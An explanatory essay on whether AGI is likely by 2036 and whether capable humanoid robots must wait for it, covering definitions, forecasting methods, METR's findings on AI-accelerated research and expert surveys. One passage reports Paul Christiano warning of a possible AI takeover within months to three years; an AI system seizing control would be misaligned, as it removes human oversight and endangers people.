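# Whether AGI Is Likely Within a Decade, and Whether Humanoid Robots Must Wait for It

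## What is being forecast, and how one date can depend on another

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, such as programming, analysis, writing and research. Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, and companies build them in the hope that they can work wherever people do. Many people forecast the two together. A common guess is that AGI will arrive within ten years and humanoid robots some years later.

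The guess combines three claims: AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, counting ten years from late 2026; it will come before the robots; and there will be a lag between them. Any of these can be wrong on its own. AGI might arrive in 2033 with useful humanoids already at work, or the robots might take another thirty years after that. The order matters most to anyone who doubts the AGI date, because if robots have to wait for AGI, any reason to doubt that date is also a reason to doubt the robot date. Otherwise, the robot date needs separate evidence.

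### What counts as AGI

Forecasters who use the word AGI are often forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, requires greater skill but sets no cost limit. It defines AGI as "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Both definitions are purely cognitive, so a system could meet either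 one even if no robot could fold a towel.

The price limit alone can change a forecast date. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, a 2023 essay, estimated that the cost of running AI of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that starts at $1,000 an hour would take a little over a year to fall to $250, five times the wage of a $50-an-hour worker, and six years to reach $1.

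Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) differs in kind, because it includes a robot. Metaculus is a website where people submit probabilities for future events, and this question has been open there since August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a prediction market, sets out what a single system has to do:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to unmask the machine exchange text, images and audio with it;
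- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions;
- average at least 90% on a broad question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every task;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one answer to each.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which holds a copy of the Metaculus page from March 2026, has the same robot clause but no longer has the 75% floor. The system must also be unified, meaning that whatever builds the car must be able to report its progress and identify the objects in front of it. A chatbot bundled with a separate assembly robot would therefore fail.

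Under this definition, AGI cannot arrive before fairly capable robots, so the order of events depends partly on how AGI is defined. Someone who treats the Metaculus date as "the AGI date" and then adds a full lag for robots counts some of the robotics twice. The overlap is only partial because the clause covers a system "equipped with appropriate actuators", which could be a pair of arms bolted to a bench. The system doesn't need legs or an affordable price, and it only has to succeed once.

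*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, criticizes the question as too strict in one way and too loose in another. The robot requirement makes it too strict, because robotics lags behind and an AI could do remote office jobs without meeting that requirement. The rest is too loose, because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas. Both criticisms seem right. Fixing the first would move the forecast date earlier, while fixing the second would move it later.

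Other definitions of AGI include even more physical requirements. According to the 2023 essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* defines AGI to include mass quantities of human-level robots, including their bodies, at less than $25 an hour. Under that definition the lag is zero, because the robots are part of what counts as AGI.

| Whose AGI | Physical work | Price limit | Effect on the lag to robots |
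|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | None | Five times human labour | Left open; robots could even come first |
| AI Futures Project | None | None | Left open; robots could even come first |
| Metaculus | Assembling a model car, once | None | Starts from a robot with fairly good hands |
| *Transformative AGI by 2043* | Human-level robots in large numbers | $25 an hour | Zero |

The wording of a question changes forecasts even within one group of respondents. 80,000 Hours describes a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace asked thousands of published AI researchers when machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. The same researchers gave only a 20% chance that AI could automate all occupations by 2079. Occupations are made up of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, so the gap is hard to defend. Whether AGI or robots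 come first is an empirical question only under purely cognitive definitions of AGI, so "AGI" without a qualifier is best kept for those definitions.

### What counts as a working humanoid

Dates for robots are just as imprecise. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks blames bad predictions on people who jump between research results, hype, deployment at scale and economic change, which happen at very different speeds. Brooks has a commercial interest, since he runs a company that sells another kind of mobile robot to warehouses and factories. But the distinction is valid regardless, and it gives at least four milestones for humanoids.

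The easiest is a staged demonstration. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids from the American company Figure tidy a bedroom in under two minutes, opening doors, hanging up clothes and putting away headphones. This shows that the robots can do these tasks at least once, in a room the company picked. Brooks complains of "humanoid theater" in homes that are really movie sets, with wide, clear walkways and no people around. By his standard, a solid demonstration works repeatedly.

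Paid work at one task is a harder test, because the robot has to keep going. For ten months in 2025, BMW Group used a Figure 02 robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to pick up sheet-metal parts and position them for welding. The robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or about 72 an hour. BMW also adapted the factory to the robot by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the plant's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the robot can keep doing a repetitive job, but almost no evidence about whether it could do the job at the next workstation.

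Most people who ask about humanoid robots picture general household or manual work. A *capable humanoid*, in this sense, does most ordinary manual work unsupervised, in places it was not trained in, at a price people will pay. Each condition rules out something now on offer. In September 2026 Figure published tests in which its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen. Market Business News reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version that had not learned from Figure's dataset of human behaviour. That is real progress at coping with new places, but at that rate a robot would get through three chores in a row only about 18% of the time, if its failures are independent. The robots had also practised these particular chores elsewhere. 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, but owners can book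 a remote expert to supervise the harder jobs, so NEO does not yet meet the "unsupervised" condition.

This milestone also includes moving around. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot able to get around just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. Figure's later work in 30 homes counts somewhat against his claim, but it covered only three chores and far too few homes to show that a robot could get around almost any of them.

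Mass deployment requires factories and willing customers as well as capable robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. But a robot that has been built is not necessarily in use. Robust AI's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots*, published by Brooks's company, distinguishes between robots produced, shipped and deployed. In November 2026, the Argentine newspaper La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reported that Tesla had started producing its Optimus humanoid but was keeping that year's units inside the company for testing and data collection. However capable robots are, their effect on jobs also depends on how many there are. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a set of employment forecasts, the forecaster Yann Riviere remarks that to make 7 million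 jobs disappear "you need a lot of robots".

The model-car clause is low on this ladder because it requires only a demonstration. Assembling one model car is demanding, but a system could do it years before anyone sells a capable humanoid. The prediction that "robots will come five years after AGI" therefore means little until the forecaster defines both "AGI" and what counts as robots having come.

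### Medians and conditional forecasts

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster imagines ten equally likely futures. In nine of them, AGI arrives in 2029, 2030, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2036, 2041, 2050 and 2070, and in the tenth it never arrives. The median of this small probability distribution is 2034, because AGI has arrived by then in five of the ten futures, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 60%. "AGI within ten years" would be a fair headline for this forecast, even though it would be false in four of the ten futures.

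The median doesn't depend on how far off the latest dates are, so changing 2070 to 2170 would leave it at 2034. The same change would raise the average, and a list that includes "never" has no average. This partly explains why two websites with almost the same AGI question show different dates. Manifold displays an expected year of about 2036, which is an average, while a 2026 listing on Metaculus has a median of November 2030. The two sites also have different forecasters, and Manifold's market is small.

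Metaculus forecasters place half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036, with a quarter on either side, so as a group they put the chance of AGI by October 2036 at about 75%. Because the question requires a robot that can build a model car, a consistent forecaster must think such a robot at least that likely by then. The AGI forecast therefore implies an optimistic view of robotics. However, the question can also resolve on a credible statement by a system's developers or on the vote of a three-person committee, without any robot building a car in public. Some forecasters may also have given the model-car requirement little thought.

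A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose capable humanoids arrive by the end of 2036 in four of the ten futures: the three with AGI in 2029, 2030 and 2032, and the one where AGI comes only in 2041. The plain chance of capable humanoids by the end of 2036 is 40%. It is 50% (three out of six) given AGI by that date, and 25% (one out of four) given no AGI by then.

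People often repeat a forecast date without the condition attached to it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it did. The experts gave it an 80% chance, and their median year of 2050 assumes that it happens, so their probability of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. The AI Futures Project's dates assume instead that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

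The lag between two events is uncertain too. On Metaculus, forecasters' median estimate is 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI, but the middle half of their probability runs from about eight months to almost ten years. A forecast that adds a fixed number of years to an AGI date leaves out uncertainty of roughly this size.

### Three ways to link the dates

In the example, the forecaster gives robots a 50% chance with AGI and a 25% chance without it, so news about AGI should change the forecast for robots. At least three different links between AGI and robots could explain the gap, and we can't tell from the two numbers alone which of them apply.

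AGI might be a prerequisite, meaning that capable humanoids cannot exist without it. The future with robots by 2036 and AGI in 2041 would then be impossible, and the 25% would drop to zero. The chance of robots by any date could not exceed the chance of AGI by that date. One capable humanoid in a world without AGI would refute the claim that AGI is a prerequisite. The BMW pilot has already refuted it for work at a single task, so anyone who still holds it has to mean general work, and has to name something such work needs that only general intelligence can supply.

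AGI might instead help robots reach a milestone sooner than they would without it, for example by writing control software, designing better hands or planning factories. Epoch AI deliberately leaves this possibility out of its production estimates, which are conditional on ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers running the expansion. How much AGI would help probably depends on the milestone. Developing software for a new chore may take little beyond thought and data, while building a million robots also takes motors, batteries and buildings.

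The two dates might also move together because the same things drive both. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) lists what has made this a golden age for deploying robots. Near the top are powerful onboard computers, graphics chips and deep learning, which AI companies also depend on. Investment is another shared cause. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus AGI question, the factors forecasters have attached to it include a collapse in AI funding and export controls on advanced chips, and either would probably hurt robot makers too. But much of Brooks's list has nothing to do with AGI. Cameras and motion sensors got cheap because of smartphones, strong motors and batteries because of electric scooters, and three-dollar processors because of household appliances.

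The links differ in what would happen if a government banned AGI and left everything else alone. If AGI is a prerequisite, capable humanoids would never arrive. If it is an accelerator, they would arrive late. If the dates only share causes, they would arrive when they would have anyway. Nobody can run that experiment, and the conditional forecasts can't replace it, because one would expect 50% with AGI and 25% without whether AGI is an accelerator or the dates only share causes. More than one link can also hold at once, and the link for household work may differ from the link for mass production.

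So whether a later AGI date should also mean a later robot date depends on the reason for the delay. Someone who expects shortages of chips and money should usually push back both dates. There is much less reason to push back the robot date if the expected problem is that AI will be poor at original research, unless robots need that ability or the robot forecast assumed AI would use it to help develop them.

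## The case for AGI within about ten years

The best argument for AGI by the end of 2036 is that AI is speeding up AI research. It already helps AI researchers work faster, and the help is growing. If it keeps growing, AI will at some point do most of the research, and an enormous automated workforce will work on whatever today's systems still lack. You can accept this argument without knowing how AI will learn to, say, remember a client's preferences for months. It is enough that researchers could eventually solve such problems, and that automation will soon make solving them much faster.

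### A simple extrapolation

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a three-input model that forecasts the arrival of the *automated coder*, a milestone on the way to AGI. An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The forecast is based on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so the model extrapolates the uplift minus one, which is the part AI adds.

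Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates today's uplift at 2x, expects the part above 1x to double every 5 months, and guesses that the automated coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

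All three inputs are judgement calls. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. That figure is the low end of the 1.04x to 1.2x range found in an experiment by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks those numbers are too low, because developers avoided taking part, or held back tasks, when they didn't want to work without AI. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in April 2026.

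The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of the same company's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, the exaggeration doesn't affect the growth rate. However, the two surveys are hard to compare because the 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey.

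Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Uplift today of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
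| Automated coder at 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling, so it barely changes the forecast date. The doubling time has a much larger effect, but it would have to average more than 29 months, almost six times Kokotajlo's figure, to push the automated coder past the end of 2036.

Some technical workers do expect a slowdown of nearly that size. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The gain over working without AI more than tripled in the first year but would grow by only half in the second, a doubling time of about 20 months. The survey measured value rather than coding speed, but a 20-month doubling time in the simple model would delay the automated coder to late 2033.

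A reader commenting on the August post raised a more basic problem, that speeding programmers up is different from replacing them. At an uplift of 20x, people could still be doing the 5% of the original work that AI cannot do at all, and a company could not finish that work without them. The project's full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which is plausible but is not something a survey of uplift can show.

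### Time horizons and revenue

The full model can also estimate the date from two other trends. One is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time for horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. But nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In that update, the forecasters cut the requirement from three years of work to one, which by itself brings the date forward by about seven months. By August, they were unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

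The other trend is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark results. The forecasters extrapolate from this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that has just built an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Partly for this reason, they assume revenue will grow more slowly than Anthropic's recent rate of tenfold a year.

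All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one because the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen results from the simple model before setting his own uplift figures. All three methods in the full model also share a projection of how fast AI capabilities will grow, so if it is too fast, all three dates are too early.

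### From automated coder to AGI

An AI company with no human programmers would still need people to decide what to build. The project's next milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such an AI would differ from one that only replaces programmers mainly in its *research taste*, the ability to pick experiments worth running. These AI researchers would then improve AI until it met the project's definition of AGI.

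The time from automated coder to AGI is much less certain than the date when the coder arrives. The August update lengthened this forecast because the forecasters had previously ignored the time needed to train a new model before an improved algorithm helps. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, sets a minimum of six months for this step in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. He also sets a maximum of two, five or ten years in many simulations, because he expects AI to speed up chip design and production as well.

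The forecasters don't fully trust their model either. It gave Halstead a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Since the forecast places AGI after the automated coder, his August probability of AGI by January 2035 was at most 80%. Lifland also set his dates later than the model's, to allow for unknown errors and because good training data may become scarce. He had done the same with an earlier model, and thinks events have proved him right.

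These probabilities also assume that development continues at full speed. To get an unconditional forecast, multiply them by the chance that nobody slows development enough to matter. For example, a forecaster who sees an 85% chance of AGI by 2036 at full speed, and a 20% chance that governments or companies delay it past 2036, has an overall forecast of 68% (0.85 × 0.80).

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

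Until late 2026, most of the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research came from surveys and counts of code. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to argue that each researcher's output had therefore more than doubled, provided the code was as good and as concise as before, but colleagues at METR disagreed.

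METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much stronger evidence. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

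The main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the result that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Without the newest of the unreleased models, the estimate was about 1.7 times, and someone who looked only at public models could attribute the whole rise to a single jump.

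METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI assistance, since progress sped up at about the time Claude, Anthropic's AI model, became able to write code unaided for hours. By August, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

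Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for a previous model. If AI really made coders 12 times as productive, the automated coder would be only four months away under Kokotajlo's simple model. But the company's rate of progress has apparently only doubled. Either the staff are exaggerating or something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, is holding the research back. Probably both are true, and the second would continue to matter as AI took over more of the work.

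Outsiders have to take much of the evidence for the doubling on trust, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying that it would help competitors go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included, so part of the apparent doubling may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4x, by treating one model's unusually large training run as a one-off jump. Rodriguez replies, perhaps correctly, that METR relied more on the removed evidence than on the graph and that this evidence made it more confident, but outsiders can't check this.

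The exact figure matters less for a ten-year forecast than one might expect. If progress stays at twice the old pace without accelerating further, the decade to 2036 will contain about 20 years of progress at the old rate. At 1.4 times the old pace, it will contain 14. So someone who thought in early 2025 that AGI was 15 or 20 years off, and who believes METR's central estimate applies to the whole field, should now expect AGI by about 2036 even without runaway feedback. The argument is weakest in applying the estimate to the whole field, since METR studied a single company and measured well-specified tasks.

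METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further gains within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that progress had less than doubled in speed. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has passed the mark of two years of progress in one year.

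### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project replaced its August forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7x acceleration due to AI, which would be five months ahead of the project's AI 2027 scenario. Even their most aggressive August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. The forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, provided nobody deliberately slows development much.

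They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gives a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. However, a model that assigned the true outcome a probability under 4% three months earlier is not a safe guide to the next few months, and most of the new estimates rely on the same report about the same company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

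Others shortened their forecasts because of progress in mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This and many similar results in 2026 weakened a common argument for expecting a long wait, that AI could only recombine what people already knew. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives progress in mathematics as a major reason.

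Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, gave three lectures in Toronto the same month. According to Forbes Australia, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a podcast with Patel, he described a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Such a risk makes little sense unless very capable AI could arrive in that time, though it is not a forecast of AGI's date.

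The heads of AI companies give similar dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that he was about 90% confident of getting what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an October 2026 interview that he expected AGI in two to three years (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). He had estimated five to ten years in December 2025, which would mean 2035 at the latest, and around 2030 in May 2026.

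Amodei and Hassabis both have money at stake. Predicting that AGI is near makes an AI company look more valuable, and by November Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock-market listing ever. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and economists to take AI seriously. However, Amodei publicly asked the industry to slow down in September, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise a share price. Their statements are best treated as weak evidence that people with inside information are not privately more sceptical. Patel and Christiano don't run AI companies, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

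### Are programming and mathematics special?

A computer can check a proof or test a program automatically. This lets developers train AI on millions of problems without marking the answers by hand, and it lets users generate thousands of attempts and keep one that works. Most professional work offers neither advantage, because no one can mark a hiring decision or a negotiating strategy in a few seconds. AI might therefore improve quickly in mathematics and programming, the two fields where it has most impressed forecasters, but much more slowly elsewhere.

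There is good evidence for such a gap. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, as long as the tasks were easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas. The forecast task length for 90% reliability was only hours or days. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that at OpenAI the length of real internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts imply. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, so this doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, but it suggests that when performance on benchmarks doubles, useful work could increase by much less.

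The usual reply is that AI only has to be good at AI research, and automated researchers can work on the rest. Much of AI research is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error rate. The abilities Hassabis lists as still missing are learning from experience, long-term memory and consistent reasoning, and researchers can build tests for all three. If AI gets better at running such experiments, it can help find methods that make it better at messier work.

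Choosing what to work on is harder to automate, because it may take months and a lot of computing power to find out whether a research direction works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but acknowledges that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Epoch AI's October test also suggests a gap, since AI models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Halstead cites early results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers, so they do little to answer the objection.

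The objection weakens forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028 more than it weakens a forecast of 2036. If the automated coder arrives in May 2028, as in the simple model, AI has more than eight and a half years left to acquire research judgement and then the harder-to-check skills of other professions. AGI would miss the deadline only if those steps took longer than that with at least some automated help, if the coding trend broke down early, or if people chose to stop development.

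## The case for a longer wait

Most AI specialists who have answered a formal survey expect AGI much later than the AI Futures Project or the heads of AI companies do. Researchers who argue for a longer wait rarely deny that AI is improving quickly, but they think today's models lack abilities that will take years to develop, or that the need for experiments and computing power will limit how much AI can speed up its own development.

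### What the expert panel forecast

The best-known "expert date" for AGI, 2050, comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's account of the first three surveys, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only 20 of the experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts in those early surveys, so the late date probably isn't due to one unusually sceptical group.

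The AGI forecast comes from the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026 and used the institute's purely cognitive definition. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree it exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove that assumption gives 20%, 40% and 60%.

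| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. Giving the experts' date as 2050 is therefore about seven years too early, and it also leaves out the chance they give to much earlier dates. If the probability builds up evenly until 2039, their forecasts imply about a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047, so their overall probability is about 40% by that year.

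These products are approximate because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the combined forecast. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it comes this century, at 90%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall probabilities for 2050 are about 86%, 24% and 15%, so the true median is 24%. The product is exact if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That is probably close to the truth for LEAP, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

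LEAP's strict definition explains some of the wait. It requires AI to beat professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the hardest one. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He would presumably give later dates under LEAP's definition, but the definition is unlikely to account for all of a gap of more than 20 years.

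The survey is also already old, since it closed months before METR's report on Anthropic and before most of the year's results in mathematics. It is hard to know how much those events would change the panel's forecasts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their forecast of AI's impact in 2040 by only 0.2 points, and its superforecasters by 0.4, on a scale where a "technology of the century" such as electricity scores 8. Those increases were arguably too small, given that AI experts have recently tended to underestimate progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

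### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP's question is about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. People argued over this format after the panel's first report in 2025. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and compressing years of research into weeks. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of the world at the end of 2030, so the 23% was a predicted vote share. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

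*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, showed that even a question about the probability of a majority verdict could mislead. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time if it happens and to report it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the expert's 23%. The institute corrected the wording in its report but defended the format, because it wants questions it can score later and nobody can score a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. It also trusts the panel as a whole more than any single member. titotal suggested asking experts for both their own belief and the verdict they expect, which seems right because comparing them would show how much the format matters.

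The AGI question avoids the vote-share mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority. The second problem remains but is probably small. An expert who puts AGI by 2050 at 40%, and expects the panel to declare AGI 90% of the time if it has arrived and 5% of the time if it hasn't, would report 39%. Slow agreement could matter more, because with a definition that covers every occupation, panelists could argue for years about the last few, and those years would count as part of the wait for AGI. The panel is due to run only through 2028, so most respondents have to imagine how a future version would vote.

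### Erdil's 2040 and Karpathy's decade

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is often the sceptic in debates about AI, but he gives a much earlier date than the panel. In November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. "Full automation" seems to include physical jobs, so his median for purely cognitive AGI could be earlier. Even if he means the same thing by both, a median of 2040 is compatible with a 35% or 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

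Erdil has also brought his forecast forward by a decade or more, though the forecasts are for slightly different events. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu, then his business partner, told Patel that AGI was another three decades away, in the mid-2050s. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes his reasoning at about that time, which was that acting independently over long periods might be a fundamentally harder problem than the specialized abilities AI already had.

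Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was "still a decade away". Listeners took this as a rebuke to people who expected AGI within two or three years. Taken literally, his forecast puts AGI in October 2035, a little over a year before the ten-year window closes at the end of 2036. He called the remaining problems tractable but difficult.

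He does not seem to have published a new date since. He has released *autoresearch*, a project in which AI agents repeatedly adjust a small training program to improve its score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes him saying that the result is not ground-breaking research "(yet)", although the improvements are real. They included changes to the settings of a standard training algorithm and even a change of random seed, which is closer to luck than to insight. He also found the agents timid with open-ended ideas. None of this shows that his forecast has changed.

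### Learning on the job

An AI model can keep notes, but it does not learn from months of work the way an employee does. A new employee is often of little use in the first week but valuable after six months, having learned which clients complain, which figures in the database are wrong and what the boss means by "soon". Someone who thinks this is the main obstacle to AGI can accept that AI solves famous mathematical problems and still doubt that it will soon replace an office manager.

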